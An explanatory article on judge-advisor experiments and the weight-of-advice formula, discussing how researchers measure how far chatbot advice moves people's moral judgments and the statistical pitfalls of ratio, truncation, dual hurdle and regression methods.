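# Measuring how far AI advice moves human moral judgments with advice-weighting methods

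## What is a judge-advisor experiment, and how is the weight of advice calculated?

A judge-advisor experiment is a psychological study of how people use advice. One person, the judge, gives an answer, hears what an advisor thinks, and may then revise the answer. The advisor can be another person or a machine. Psychologists have run these experiments since the 1990s, mostly on factual questions such as the distance between two cities. They usually summarize the result as one number, the weight of advice, which is how far the judge moves toward the advice divided by the gap between the judge's first answer and the advice. Researchers are now applying the design to moral questions, with an AI system as the advisor.

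In a simple example, a participant reads about a junior accountant who finds that her boss has been shifting expenses from one quarter to the next to make the figures look better. The participant rates whether she should report him on a slider from 0 (certainly not) to 100 (certainly), and chooses 60. A chatbot then argues that she should report him and recommends 80. The participant reconsiders and moves the slider to 65.

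People who worry or hope that chatbots will change moral opinions want to know how large the change typically is. One chatbot can give the same advice to a great many people. Most moral questions have no known correct answer, so researchers can't simply check whether the advice made a person's judgment more accurate. The weight of advice can be calculated without one, and it measures the influence of a chatbot, a friend and a stranger on the same scale.

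### The procedure and the formula

The experimenter records three positions on the same scale. The initial judgment (I) comes first, before the judge knows anything about the advice. Then the judge sees the advice (A), usually beside a reminder of his or her own first answer. Last comes the final judgment (F), which the judge is free to leave exactly where it was. The formula is

weight of advice = (F − I) / (A − I)

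The top of the fraction is how far the judge moved, and the bottom is the advice distance, the gap between the judge's first answer and the advice. For the accountant's case, this gives (65 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 5 / 20 = 0.25, so the reader moved a quarter of the way to the advice. If w stands for the weight, solving the formula for F gives F = (1 − w) × I + w × A. The measure is called a weight because the final judgment is an average in which the advice counts for w and the judge's first answer counts for 1 − w. Here that is 0.75 × 60 + 0.25 × 80 = 65.

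| I | A | F | Shift | Weight | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 80 | 60 | 0 | 0 | No movement |
| 60 | 80 | 65 | 5 | 0.25 | A quarter of the way |
| 60 | 80 | 80 | 20 | 1 | Full adoption of the advice |
| 60 | 80 | 55 | −5 | −0.25 | Movement away from the advice |
| 60 | 80 | 90 | 30 | 1.5 | Movement past the advice |
| 60 | 40 | 55 | 5 | 0.25 | A quarter of the way, downward |

In the last row, the chatbot argues for a number lower than the participant's initial answer. If the participant moves toward the advice, both differences in the formula are negative, so the weight is still positive.

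The shift in the fourth column is the movement in scale points, counted as positive when it goes toward the advice. It is easily confused with the weight, but the two can differ greatly. Suppose two readers both start at 60 and end at 65, a shift of 5 points. The first received advice of 65 and adopted it fully, which gives a weight of 1. The second received advice of 100 and closed an eighth of the gap, which gives a weight of 0.125. The shift is the measure to use for how much people's moral views change after a conversation with a chatbot, and the weight is the one for how much influence they gave the chatbot.

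### Where the method came from

Sniezek and Buckley (1995) introduced the judge-advisor system in *Cueing and Cognitive Conflict in Judge-Advisor Decision Making*. According to Treffenstädt (2017), in *The Consequences of Disregarding Advice in Judge-Advisor Systems*, they meant to fill a gap between research on group decisions, which mostly studied groups of equals, and research on individual decisions, which left other people out. Neither helped much in understanding a patient who hears a doctor's opinion and then decides alone.

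When a judge chooses between options, researchers can measure the proportion of decisions that match the advice, but this measure is coarse unless each judge makes many decisions. Researchers came to prefer numerical estimates because every answer yields a graded score. For the formula, Treffenstädt refers readers to Harvey and Fischer (1997), who studied why people take advice in *Taking Advice*. They gave people a low, medium or high level of training on a judgment task, then tested them with advice available but no feedback. Everyone took more advice from advisors with more experience than themselves, as one would expect of people who want better answers. But even experienced judges took some advice from novices, which Harvey and Fischer attributed to a reluctance to reject help completely. Experienced judges also took about twice as much advice on the most important judgments, apparently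 to share responsibility for a serious mistake.

Any weight of advice may include points that someone conceded out of courtesy, or to avoid being wrong alone. The formula counts these points the same as points conceded to a good argument.

In *Receiving Other People's Advice* (Yaniv, 2004), thirty students estimated the years of fifteen historical events, such as the opening of the Suez Canal. They then answered the same questions again, but for each one they were shown their own earlier estimate (1905, say) and the estimate of an "advisor K" (1830). The advice came from a pool of 50 estimates that other students had made earlier, with a different advisor for every question. Students earned a small bonus for each final estimate that was more accurate than average, and they were not told the right answers during the experiment. In over 95% of cases, the final estimate lay between the student's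 first estimate and the advisor's, so weights below 0 or above 1 were rare. Researchers in this field typically set negative weights to 0, and some discard every case that falls outside the range from 0 to 1.

Kämmer, Choshen-Hillel and colleagues (2023) reviewed 143 studies from 2006 to 2020 in *A Systematic Review of Empirical Studies on Advice-Based Decisions*. In the typical laboratory study they describe, participants answer quantitative questions, see the opinion of one or more anonymous peers, and revise their answers, all within minutes. Participants usually can't choose whether to receive the advice, which is often just a number. Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2018) point out in *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information* that most of it is not strictly advice, because the people who supplied it were only answering the question for themselves. A chatbot that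 argues its case to the reader differs considerably from this.

### Egocentric discounting

Judges in these experiments stay closer to their own first answer than to the advice, even when they have no reason to think they are the better judge. Giving one's own judgment more weight than an equally good judgment from someone else is called egocentric discounting. *Advice Taking in Decision Making* (Yaniv and Kleinberger, 2000) explains advice-taking through egocentric discounting and the idea that people form a view of an advisor's reputation quickly and revise it unevenly, so a good reputation may be easier to lose than to gain.

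In Yaniv's study of historical dates the mean weight was 0.27, and 28 of the 30 students averaged below 0.5. For factual estimates there is a simple case for something nearer an even split, since the errors of two independent people partly cancel. The Suez Canal opened in 1869. Halfway between 1905 and 1830 is 1867.5, which is almost right, while a student who gave the advice a weight of 0.27 would have answered about 1885. Errors do not always fall so conveniently on opposite sides of the truth, but taking independent, well-meant advice does tend to make judges more accurate, a result that Schultze, Stern and Schulz-Hardt (2025), in *Learning Processes in the Judge–Advisor System*, count among the most robust in the field. (Whether moral judgments ought to follow the same arithmetic is another matter.)

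Yaniv argues that judges discount advice because they know why they said 1905 but not why advisor K said 1830. If so, better-informed people should discount more, because they can recall more reasons for their own answers, and in his data they did. Another explanation is anchoring, in which people start from their first answer and adjust too little away from it. *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?* (2018) challenges both explanations. People still discount advice about novel situations, where they have hardly more evidence for their own opinion than for the advisor's. In some experiments they also discount advice that arrives before they have seen the task, when they have no first answer to anchor on. The evidence on this last point is mixed, however, since Trouche and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who had not yet formed an opinion weighed others' opinions in a largely unbiased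 way.

People overrate their own ability, but this doesn't seem to fully explain why they discount advice. Trouche and colleagues report earlier work by Soll and Mannes in which judges overrated themselves, yet still discounted advice after the researchers had allowed for that. In *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making* (Zonca, Giampino and colleagues, 2026), participants judged the direction of moving dots with help from seven artificial advisers of varying skill. In the second of two experiments, the researchers told participants how accurate and how well calibrated both they and the adviser were, and participants still favored their own judgment.

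Trouche and colleagues tested the access-to-reasons explanation by asking 99 people to estimate life expectancy in eight countries, then showing them each question again with their own answer and somebody else's. On one question, the experimenters switched the labels, presenting the participant's real answer as advice and a number they had supplied as the participant's own. If people rely on the reasons that led them to their first answer, they should have favoured the supposed advice. The 76 participants who did not notice the switch gave it an average weight of 0.39, which is less than an even split. On the correctly labelled questions, the average weight on advice was 0.23. The higher weight on the disguised answer could mean that participants' reasons had some influence, or only that people favour a number they have seen before. A second experiment made both numbers equally familiar,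 and the weight on the disguised answer fell to 0.26. People seem to give an opinion considerably more weight when they believe it is their own, regardless of the reasons behind it.

People might still be inventing reasons after the fact for whichever number is labeled as theirs. To test this, Trouche and colleagues ran another experiment in which they asked participants to answer as quickly as possible, and discounting was as strong as before. This evidence is weaker because participants still took about 5.4 seconds on average, compared with 6.3 seconds without the instruction, and that is probably enough time to think of a reason.

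They propose that people evolved to be wary by default of what others tell them, because a speaker's interests rarely match the listener's perfectly. Trust in the speaker or a good argument can override this wariness. If they are right, experiments in which the advice is a number from a stranger, with no reasons given, are a poor guide to what happens when a chatbot gives reasons to someone who already relies on it.

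The best estimate of how much people discount advice comes from *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022), which pooled 346 effect sizes from 129 independent datasets with 17,296 participants. On average, people moved 39% of the way to the advice. The strongest predictor of how far they moved was what they had heard about the advisor. They moved 32% of the way when the description suggested low-quality advice, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested high quality. The evidence that people give more weight to seemingly good advisors is solid, but the paper is not quite consistent on whether they distinguish poor advisors from neutral ones. Its regression found a difference between the two (p = 0.037), but its discussion treats them as equivalent. The judges' age, gender and national culture made no detectable difference, although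 the data include few children or older adults.

The 39% average hides differences between studies and between the conditions within them. These differences account for more than 99% of the variation in the pooled results, and chance differences between samples account for the rest. The average is also probably somewhat high. Bailey and colleagues found signs of publication bias, and a statistical correction suggests that about eight studies with low weights are missing.

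### From estimates to moral dilemmas

Bailey and colleagues also compared objective questions, which have one correct answer, with subjective or uncertain ones. When the advisor's description was neutral, people moved 35% of the way toward the advice on objective questions and 55% on subjective or uncertain ones. They may think that consensus settles matters of opinion, or they may just feel less sure of their own answers.

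The subjective category is too varied to show that moral advice also carries a lot of weight. It includes ratings of physicians as well as forecasts of coffee sales, which have a correct answer that nobody knows yet. For questions of pure taste, Bailey and colleagues cite an experiment by Van Swol with the opposite result, in which people took more advice on a demanding factual estimate than on a matter of personal preference. Moral judgments might behave like sales forecasts, like tastes, or like neither, since many people hold their moral views much more firmly than they would hold a sales forecast.

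The results also depend a lot on which moral questions the experimenter asks. A sacrificial dilemma involves harming one person to save several. In the best-known example, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and a bystander can divert it onto a side track where it will kill one. An everyday dilemma involves an ordinary conflict, such as whether to keep a promise at some cost to oneself, or the accountant's choice between her boss and her professional duty.

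The trolley story stipulates that either five people die or one does, so an advisor can add little except a view about whether killing one to save five is right. In the accountant's story, many of the facts are uncertain. Her boss may have an innocent explanation, she may lose her job, and the law may or may not protect her if she speaks up. A chatbot could move the reader's slider from 60 to 65 by describing the legal protection for whistleblowers, which corrects a belief about the risks to her, or by arguing for honesty over loyalty. The weight of advice is 0.25 in both cases.

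## When does the weight-of-advice formula mislead?

Most faults in the weight-of-advice ratio come from its denominator, the gap between the advice and the judge's first answer. Experimenters who ask about city distances can make up advice to produce any gap they want. They have less freedom with moral questions because the slider is short and a chatbot that consistently takes one position gives everyone the same number, including people who already agree with it.

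### Advice close to the first answer

The weight of advice is undefined when a reader's initial rating equals the advice, for example when both are 80, because the formula divides by zero. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology, notes this problem. Analysts have to drop these readers, who agreed with the chatbot from the start. Dropping them does no harm when measuring how far people yield when they disagree, but an estimate of how much a chatbot changes opinion among everyone who consults it has to include them.

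The formula also magnifies noise when the advice is close to the initial judgment. People seldom put a slider back on exactly the same spot, even when nothing has changed their minds, and an accidental movement of e points changes the weight by e / (A − I). Five points of noise change it by 0.25 when the advice is 20 points away, by 1 when it is 5 points away and by 2.5 when it is 2 points away. So a participant who starts at 75, receives advice of 80 and drifts to 80 by accident gets a weight of 1, as if she had fully accepted the advice. If she drifts to 70 instead, her weight is −1.

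The usual remedy is to leave out cases where the gap between the initial estimate and the advice is below some minimum. For *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, Liu and Sinchaisri (2026) asked 69 people in an online game to forecast figures such as the number of applications to a city grant program. Participants then saw a number labeled as the advice of the city's own AI system, a personal AI assistant or a human expert, and could revise their forecasts. Liu and Sinchaisri excluded gaps of less than 5 units and also tried cut-offs of 1 and 10. The mean weights hardly changed across the three cut-offs, ranging from 0.42 to 0.45 for the human expert.

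This is less reassuring than it looks, because the forecasts could run up to 1,000, and five units on that scale equal half a point on a slider from 0 to 100. To stop five points of noise on such a slider from changing any weight by more than 0.25, a moral study would have to exclude everyone whose first judgment was within 20 points of the advice. That could be most of the sample if the advice is close to the popular view.

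Noise averages out when each person answers many questions. Rebholz, Röseler and Groß compared several ways in which outside numbers pull people's estimates in *Assimilation to External Cues*, using data from three published experiments with 344 participants. Their measure of how much each person relied on advice was highly reliable, while the equivalent measure for anchoring was not reliable at all. Noise can cancel over 60 quick estimates from one person, but not when that person spends ten minutes discussing a single dilemma with a chatbot.

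### The ends of the scale

A reader who starts at 98 can't receive advice 20 points higher, because the scale ends at 100. If the chatbot recommends 100, her possible weights are badly lopsided. Moving up two points gives her a weight of 1, the highest possible, while moving down two points gives −1 and moving down 10 gives −5.

Some experimenters control the gap between a participant's answer and the advice by calculating the advice from that answer. Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt (2015), in *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization*, did this in six experiments. In the first, 27 students estimated 60 airline distances between European capitals. The students believed that the advice came from someone who had ranked 7th out of 100 on the same task, but the computer produced it by raising or lowering each student's estimate by 5% to 75%. When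 the result would have been implausibly small or large, the computer showed a random number instead, and the researchers later discarded the trial. They discarded 5.8% of trials for this reason in the first experiment and between 1.3% and 3.5% in four of the others.

In the remaining experiment, participants estimated the years of historical events on a scale from 1800 to 2013. If the planned advice fell outside this range, the computer reversed its direction, so a participant who should have seen a later year saw an earlier one. This keeps the trial usable and seems harmless for dates. On a moral question, however, reversing the direction means that the chatbot argues for the opposite conclusion, so participants near the top of the slider would see different arguments from everyone else.

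A short scale also ties the size of the gap to the reader's initial opinion. If the chatbot always recommends 80, only readers who start below 30 are more than 50 points away from it. These readers may differ from the rest in many other ways, such as how firmly they hold their views.

### Cutting weights to the range 0 to 1

Schultze and colleagues truncated their weights, setting negative ones to 0 and those above 1 to 1. This does little harm with factual estimates, because few people have a reason to move away from a stranger's guess about a distance. But moral advice may well provoke people. A reader who finds a chatbot preachy when it advises her to report her boss may become less willing to do so, and truncation would change her negative weight to 0.

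Suppose 60 of 100 readers move a quarter of the way toward the advice and 40 move away by the same proportion. The mean weight is 0.05. Truncation changes the 40 negative weights to zeros, which triples the mean to 0.15 and makes the readers who moved away look as if they had not moved.

Truncation can also make noise look like influence. If the chatbot affects nobody, the gap is always 20 points, and half the readers drift 5 points toward the advice while half drift 5 points away from it, the true mean weight is 0 but the truncated mean is 0.125. Discarding the negative cases is worse because it raises the mean to 0.25. In Liu and Sinchaisri's forecasting game, truncation made almost no difference, lowering the human expert's mean weight by at most 0.02, but their participants had little reason to resent a forecast.

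### Why an average of ratios can go wrong

Suppose one person starts at 50, hears advice of 52 and ends at 54, for a weight of 2. Another starts at 20, hears advice of 80 and stays at 20, for a weight of 0. Their mean weight is 1, which would normally indicate full adoption of the advice, even though they moved a total of 4 points and the advice was a total of 62 points away from their starting judgments.

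| Way of summarizing the two people | Result |
|---|---|
| Average the weights | 1 |
| Cut the weights to the range 0 to 1, then average | 0.5 |
| Exclude gaps under 5 points, then average | 0 |
| Divide total movement by total advice distance | 4 / 62 = 0.06 |
| Fit one weight to both people by least squares | 8 / 3,604 = 0.002 |

The least-squares method in the last row looks for the single weight w that best predicts everyone's movement. It minimizes the sum of the squared errors, where each error is (F − I) − w × (A − I). The solution is

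w = sum of (A − I) × (F − I) / sum of (A − I)²

This is also an average of the individual weights, with each case counted in proportion to its squared gap. In the example, the second person's gap is 30 times the first person's, so the second person counts 900 times as much. The result is therefore almost unaffected by noise in cases with small gaps, but it depends heavily on cases with large ones.

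In real data, the choice between averaging the ratios and fitting a single weight can change which advisor appears most influential. When Liu and Sinchaisri averaged the ratios, the mean weight was 0.38 for the city's AI, 0.41 for the personal AI and 0.44 for the human expert. When they fitted one weight per source by least squares, the city's AI went from least influential to most, with a weight of 0.65 against 0.55 for each of the other two. The increase for all three implies that participants moved a larger share of the way toward the advice in rounds where it was far from their initial judgment.

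I would not trust either ranking. The 95% interval for the city's AI under least squares runs from 0.42 to 0.79, and the differences between the averaged ratios could be due to chance. Each source also appeared with different forecasting tasks, always in the same order. Adding five participants whom the main analysis had left out raised the city AI's fitted weight from 0.65 to 0.70, a large change for so few people.

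The average of individual ratios is the natural summary of how a typical person responds, as long as it isn't dominated by cases where the initial judgment was already close to the advice. Total movement divided by total distance better measures how much disagreement the advice removed. The two results can differ without either being wrong.

### People who ignore, adopt or compromise

Even a plausible mean weight can fail to describe any individual reader. A mean of 0.3 among 100 readers could come from 100 people who each moved 30% of the way to the chatbot's number, or from 70 who ignored it and 30 who adopted it. If they all started at 40 and the chatbot recommended 80, everyone in the first group would end at 52, slightly in favor of reporting the boss. In the second group, 70 people would still lean against reporting and 30 would be firmly for it.

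*Decline, Adopt, or Compromise* (Himmelstein and Budescu, 2022) cites Soll and Larrick's 2009 observation that weights typically cluster at 0, at 1 and in between. Some people choose between their own answer and the advice, while others average the two. This changes the meaning of egocentric discounting, because a low mean weight may come largely from people who don't change their answer at all, and much less from a general habit of giving one's own opinion extra weight.

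Himmelstein and Budescu's dual hurdle model treats the two processes separately. In the first stage, the judge declines the advice (weight 0), adopts it (weight 1) or decides to compromise. The model gives declining a score u and adopting a score v, both relative to compromising, and converts them into probabilities:

P(decline) = exp(u) / (1 + exp(u) + exp(v))

P(adopt) = exp(v) / (1 + exp(u) + exp(v))

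P(compromise) = 1 / (1 + exp(u) + exp(v))

To calculate each score, the analyst multiplies predictors, such as the advice distance or the type of advisor, by coefficients estimated from the data and adds the results. If exp(u) is 0.8 and exp(v) is 0.2, the probabilities are 40%, 10% and 50%.

The second stage applies only to people who compromise. Their weights follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1, with mean m and a second parameter that sets how tightly the weights cluster around m. Predictors can affect both parameters. The overall mean weight is P(adopt) + P(compromise) × m. With the probabilities above and m = 0.4, it is 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.3, a third way to get the same average.

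Separating the stages matters for research on AI advice. Himmelstein and Budescu reanalyzed experiments by Logg and colleagues, who had found that people give more weight to advice when they believe it comes from an algorithm. The effect arose in the first stage, where both laypeople and experts were more likely to adopt the algorithm's number outright. Those who compromised did not move further for an algorithm. If moral advice works the same way, an AI label would lead more people to adopt the advice outright without making those who compromise move further. Researchers could not tell from the mean weight whether this had happened or everyone had moved slightly further toward the advice.

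The largest application of the model so far is a 2026 meta-analysis by Helmer, Ventura and colleagues, *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, which covers more than 100,000 observations from 49 judge-advisor studies. Compromise was the most common response overall, and full adoption was relatively rare. But the pattern varied a great deal between studies and participants, and in some studies people declined advice more often than they compromised. So researchers can't safely infer the mixture of responses in a new study from its mean weight, especially if the study asks a new kind of question.

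The dual hurdle model only allows weights from 0 to 1, so the analyst must truncate or discard every case of movement away from the advice. This weakness matters more for moral advice than for distances. The model also counts people as ignoring the advice only if their answer doesn't change at all. People who type 1,200 kilometers can easily type it again, but a reader who means to leave a slider alone may put it back one point off, and the model will then count her as having compromised.

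### How the weight changes with advice distance

Schultze and colleagues found that as advice got further from a student's own estimate, the weight the student gave it rose steeply and then declined slowly. When the advice was 5% away from the estimate, students ignored it about 80% of the time. In the curve fitted to the first experiment, the weight peaks at a distance of around 50%, where it is about 0.2 higher than at 5%. Earlier experiments by Yaniv had suggested that the weight only declines with distance.

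That is a large effect for this field. In their third experiment, which used the same distance-estimation task, half of the 39 participants had an advisor who supposedly ranked 7th out of 100, and the other half had one who supposedly ranked 78th. The mean weights of the two groups differed by 0.11. Moving the advice from very near to moderately far therefore changed the mean weight about twice as much as replacing a poor advisor with a good one.

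The pattern held for estimates of calories and historical dates as well as distances. Schultze and colleagues think Yaniv missed the rise because he grouped advice into three broad bands by how far it was from people's own estimates, so the very closest advice was averaged with the rest of the "near" band. They also tested another possible explanation, that presenting advice in bands changes how people respond to it, but found no such effect in 104 students.

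Their explanation is that people treat a close enough opinion as practically the same as their own, and see no need to adjust. Yet students' confidence in their answers rose most after near advice, even though they mostly left those answers alone. A chatbot that agrees with a reader about the accountant might likewise make her more certain that she is right without changing where she sets the slider. The weight of advice would then be zero or undefined and would miss the effect, which is a serious omission for anyone worried about AI reinforcing people's moral opinions. Confidence ratings before and after the advice would detect this.

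Unlike the weight, the shift grew as the advice became more distant in every experiment, even when the advice was 150% above the student's own estimate. Social judgment theory, an account of attitude change from the 1960s, predicts that very distant messages move people less than moderately distant ones, and Schultze and colleagues cite several older studies of attitudes that found this. Their own data, on estimates of calories and distances, did not fit the theory. Moral opinions are arguably more like the attitudes in the older studies than like calorie estimates, so extreme moral advice could still backfire.

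This makes it hard to compare advisors whose advice lies at different distances from the reader's initial judgment. Suppose readers start at 60, a chatbot recommends 62 and a priest recommends 90, and the readers trust the two equally. Most will see 62 as what they already think and leave the slider alone, so the chatbot's weight will be lower despite the equal trust. The same problem affects comparisons between groups of readers. If a chatbot's views are closer to those of young people than to those of old people, the two groups can have different weights even if they trust it equally.

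Part of the problem is arithmetic. If every reader moves 6 points toward the advice out of courtesy, regardless of distance, the weight is 0.6 for advice 10 points away and 0.1 for advice 60 points away. An experimenter can avoid these distortions by giving each advisor the same set of gaps between advice and initial judgment, as Schultze and colleagues did for their good and poor advisors. When the advice has to be the advisor's real opinion, the experimenter can only adjust for distance in the analysis.

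### Regression weights instead of ratios

Rebholz, Biella and Hütter (2024), in *Mixed-effects regression weights for advice taking and related phenomena of information sampling*, propose to stop calculating a ratio for each judgment. They estimate the weight with a regression that predicts the final judgment from the initial judgment and the advice. It is a mixed-effects model, meaning that it estimates an average weight together with how much the weight varies between people and between questions. For person i and dilemma j, the basic form is

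F_ij = I_ij + w_ij × (A_ij − I_ij) + e_ij

w_ij = b0 + p_i + q_j + b1 × X_ij

The first line is the weighted average plus an error term, e, for movement in scale points that the advice does not explain. The second line breaks the weight into parts. The average weight is b0, p is how far this person's weight tends to be above or below that average, and q is the same for the dilemma. X is anything that might change the weight, such as whether the advisor is an AI (1) or a human (0), and b1 is the size of that change.

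For example, suppose b0 is 0.30, p is 0.10 for a reader who is more receptive than most, q is −0.05 for a dilemma on which people are stubborn, and b1 is 0.05 for an AI advisor. The weight is their sum, 0.40. If the reader starts at 60 and the chatbot recommends 80, the model predicts a final judgment of 68. If she ends at 65 instead, e is −3.

Schreiner, Quevedo Pütter and Rebholz (2024), in *Time for an Update*, applied the model to beliefs rated on a slider. They showed 297 people 20 psychological hypotheses, such as that hungry people are more cooperative than full ones. Participants rated how likely each hypothesis was to be true, saw the results of 4 to 12 invented studies, and rated it again. The share of studies that supported the hypothesis served as the advice, so three positive results out of four counted as advice of 75 on a 100-point scale.

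| Part of the model | Estimate in Schreiner and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Average weight when all predictors are 0 (b0) | 0.63 |
| Standard deviation between people (p) | 0.24 |
| Standard deviation between hypotheses (q) | 0.05 |
| Change in weight from lowest to highest self-rated expertise | −0.31 |
| Change in weight for each additional study | +0.01 |
| Standard deviation of the error (e) | 16 points |

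People differed far more than hypotheses did, and those who thought themselves knowledgeable moved much less, even though nobody had investigated the hypotheses. The first row, b0, is the weight for an imaginary case in which every predictor, including the number of studies, equals 0, so it is not the average weight in the data. When Schreiner and colleagues added another term for distance, b0 fell from 0.63 to 0.51 although the data were the same. Analysts can avoid this confusion by measuring each predictor from its mean.

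The added term also let them look for the curve that Schultze and colleagues had found. A straight-line model had shown no effect of distance, but with the added term the weight rose and then fell as distance grew. It peaked at a gap of about 47 points, where it was roughly 0.12 higher than for evidence that matched the person's first answer. They ran this analysis after seeing the main results, so it is only suggestive, but it is still useful evidence that the distance problem may carry over from open-ended estimates to short sliders.

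The regression deals with several of the ratio's faults. When A equals I, the model predicts no movement, so the analyst can keep the case, though it contributes nothing to the estimate of the weight. Small gaps between A and I no longer magnify noise, because the regression doesn't divide by the gap. Weights can be negative or greater than 1, so the analyst doesn't need to truncate them. The regression can also handle more than one advisor, whereas a separate ratio for each could not divide the movement among them. When Liu and Sinchaisri showed participants advice from both AI systems together, a simpler regression of this type gave a weight of 0.37 to the city's AI, 0.28 to the personal AI and 0.35 to the participant's own forecast.

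Rebholz and colleagues grant in *Reassessing selected wisdom of crowds findings by process-consistent statistical modeling* that the ratio is still easy to calculate and understand. When they reanalyzed older data with the new method, they again found that people give more weight to algorithms than to other people.

The regression also relies on assumptions, and moral slider data fit several of them poorly. It assumes errors of about the same size everywhere on the scale, but a rating of 98 can't vary upward by 16 points. Cases with large gaps between the initial judgment and the advice still have the most influence on the estimate, so if the weight depends on the size of the gap and the model leaves that out, the estimate mainly describes people who disagreed strongly with the advice. In its basic form, the regression counts any general drift toward the advice as influence, whatever caused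 it. It also treats the initial judgment, I, as exact, but I appears on both sides of the equation, so random error in it can produce a positive weight by itself.

Regression also needs the advice to vary independently of the first answers. *Stuck on Suggestions* generally prefers regression to the ratio but warns that it works less well when judge and advisor draw on the same information. This happens when a reader and a chatbot have both read the same story about the accountant. A similar problem arises with two chatbots that nearly always agree, because regression can't separate their influences.

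Finally, the regression model assumes that people's weights form a bell curve around the average. If most readers either ignore the chatbot or adopt its number, few of them will have a weight near the average, which is also a problem with ratios. The dual hurdle model represents those clusters but can't represent readers who move away from the advice. The regression can, but it smooths over the clusters. Until someone combines the two, the simplest safeguard is to plot every reader's shift against the advice distance, which shows who stayed put, who adopted the advice and who moved away from it.

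## How can the method handle moral judgments that are not numbers?

To calculate a weight of advice, an experimenter needs numerical answers from both the judge and the advisor. An estimate of the distance between two cities is already a number, but the opinion that an accountant should report her boss usually isn't, whether it comes from a person or a chatbot. Researchers have used sliders, short lists of ordered options, yes-or-no choices, and choices combined with confidence ratings. The same change of mind can look large in one format and not show up in another.

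### Sliders between two actions

The simplest solution is to put one action at each end of a slider. *What Should (A)I Do?* (Wolff, 2026) used this approach in the third of four studies for a dissertation on moral advice. For each of four dilemmas, two sacrificial and two everyday, the 361 participants read two short recommendations, one labeled as an AI's and one as a person's. They then marked a position from 0 (completely option A) to 100 (completely option B). When the advisors disagreed, participants showed no general preference for either. When the advisors agreed, average ratings differed by about 24 points in the sacrificial dilemmas and 26 in the everyday ones, depending on which action they recommended.

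The method needs no new formulas if people give their moral judgments on a slider. But Wolff's participants answered only once, after the advice, so the 24 points are the gap between people who heard opposite advice. They don't measure how far anyone moved from a first judgment.

A slider has no place for a third option. If the chatbot persuades a reader that the accountant should first talk to her boss, the reader can only move the slider toward the middle, which looks like indecision. Ratings are also ambiguous. A 70 could mean that the reasons mostly favor reporting, that the reader is fairly sure about reporting, or that the reader would probably report in the accountant's place. The experimenter should ask for one of these and word the question the same way before and after the advice.

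### Advice that names an action but no number

A chatbot that says "she should report him" does not give a numerical value for A. The researcher has to choose one, and the weight depends heavily on that choice.

| Position given to the advice | Weight for a reader who moves from 40 to 55 | Weight for a reader who moves from 80 to 90 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 90 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| 70 | 0.50 | −1.00 |

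The second reader agreed with the chatbot from the start and became more convinced. If the researcher codes the advice as 70, this reader seems to have moved away from it.

Putting the advice at the end of the scale avoids this, because nobody can start beyond it. It is also easy to do and leaves the researcher no discretion. However, it treats every recommendation as if the advisor were certain. Wolff worded the advice as cautious suggestions to avoid provoking resistance, and placing a cautious suggestion at 100 overstates it. The weight also becomes (F − I) / (100 − I), the share of the remaining distance to 100 that the reader moved. *General method*, a chapter of a thesis on advice-taking, rejects a calculation of this kind for confidence ratings. On a scale that ends at 50, moving from 48 to 49 would score 50% and moving from 48 to 50 would score 100%, but people probably don't use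 a scale that precisely.

Another approach is to have independent raters read the advice and mark on the scale where its author seems to stand. The average rating would distinguish a firm recommendation from a hesitant one. But if some raters say 70 and others say 90, the first reader's weight could be anything from 0.30 to 0.50, so the researcher should report how much the raters disagreed. The raters may also interpret the advice differently from the participants. For example, a participant who strongly opposes reporting the boss might take a mild suggestion for a firm one.

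The researcher could instead ask the chatbot for its own rating on the same slider. If participants see that rating, the study becomes an ordinary judge-advisor experiment. In some of the experiments in *General method*, for example, participants chose between two answers, and the advisor's picture moved along the answer bar to show how confident the advice was. But showing a number changes the advice, since participants can copy it without considering the argument. If they don't see the rating, the weight describes how far they moved toward a number they didn't know. The chatbot's rating may also be unstable. Wolff cites earlier research in which ChatGPT gave opposite answers to the same dilemma when the wording changed, although newer models seem more consistent. A researcher should at least repeat the question several times and average the answers.

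The last possibility is to ask each participant where the chatbot would put the slider. This records the advice as she understood it, which is arguably the right basis for measuring her reliance on it. But her understanding may depend on her own opinion. Suppose she moves from 40 to 55. If she thinks the chatbot meant 80, her weight on the advice is 0.375, but if she likes the chatbot and assumes it meant 60, her weight is 0.75. Asking before her final judgment also draws attention to the gap between her and the chatbot, while if she is asked afterwards, she may describe the advice to fit her answer.

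None of the four placements is clearly right, so the shift is the better main measure when the advice has no number, because it requires only the direction of the advice. A researcher who also wants a weight can calculate it for two plausible placements and report both. The placement matters less in comparisons between advisors. If readers with the same first answer receive the same text under an AI label and a human label, the ratio between the two weights is the same wherever the researcher places the advice.

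Wolff's third study shows how much the absolute number can vary. When researchers randomly assign people to opposite advice, the two groups should start from about the same average. If people also give equal weight to advice in both directions, the researcher can estimate the weight without any first answers:

weight = difference between the groups' average final ratings / distance between the two pieces of advice

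The 24-point difference in the sacrificial dilemmas gives a weight of 0.24 for the two advisors together if the advice is placed at 0 and 100, and 0.40 if it is placed at 20 and 80. The average in judge-advisor experiments is 0.39, which is well above the first weight and slightly below the second, so we can't tell from this study whether people discount moral advice more than other advice.

### Yes-or-no choices

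Many moral psychologists ask only which action a participant would choose. The usual measure is then the switch rate:

switch rate = number who first disagreed and then chose the advised option / number who first disagreed

When people choose between two options, the switch rate is an average weight of advice. If the rejected option is coded as 0 and the advised option as 1, each person who first disagreed with the advice has a weight of 1 if they switch and 0 if they don't. The researcher doesn't have to decide where the advice falls on a scale, but the measure misses any shift in judgment that doesn't change someone's choice.

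| Slider position before and after | Shift | Weight, with advice at 100 | Result as a yes-or-no choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 to 55 | 10 | 0.18 | Switched |
| 10 to 45 | 35 | 0.39 | Did not switch |
| 60 to 90 | 30 | 0.75 | Not counted, because the person already agreed |

The switch rate also depends on how many people started close to the middle. Suppose a chatbot moves every reader 10 points toward reporting the boss. If 30 of the 100 readers who leaned against reporting started within 10 points of the middle, the switch rate is about 30%. On a more divisive question, where only 5 of 100 started that close, the same 10-point move gives a switch rate of about 5%.

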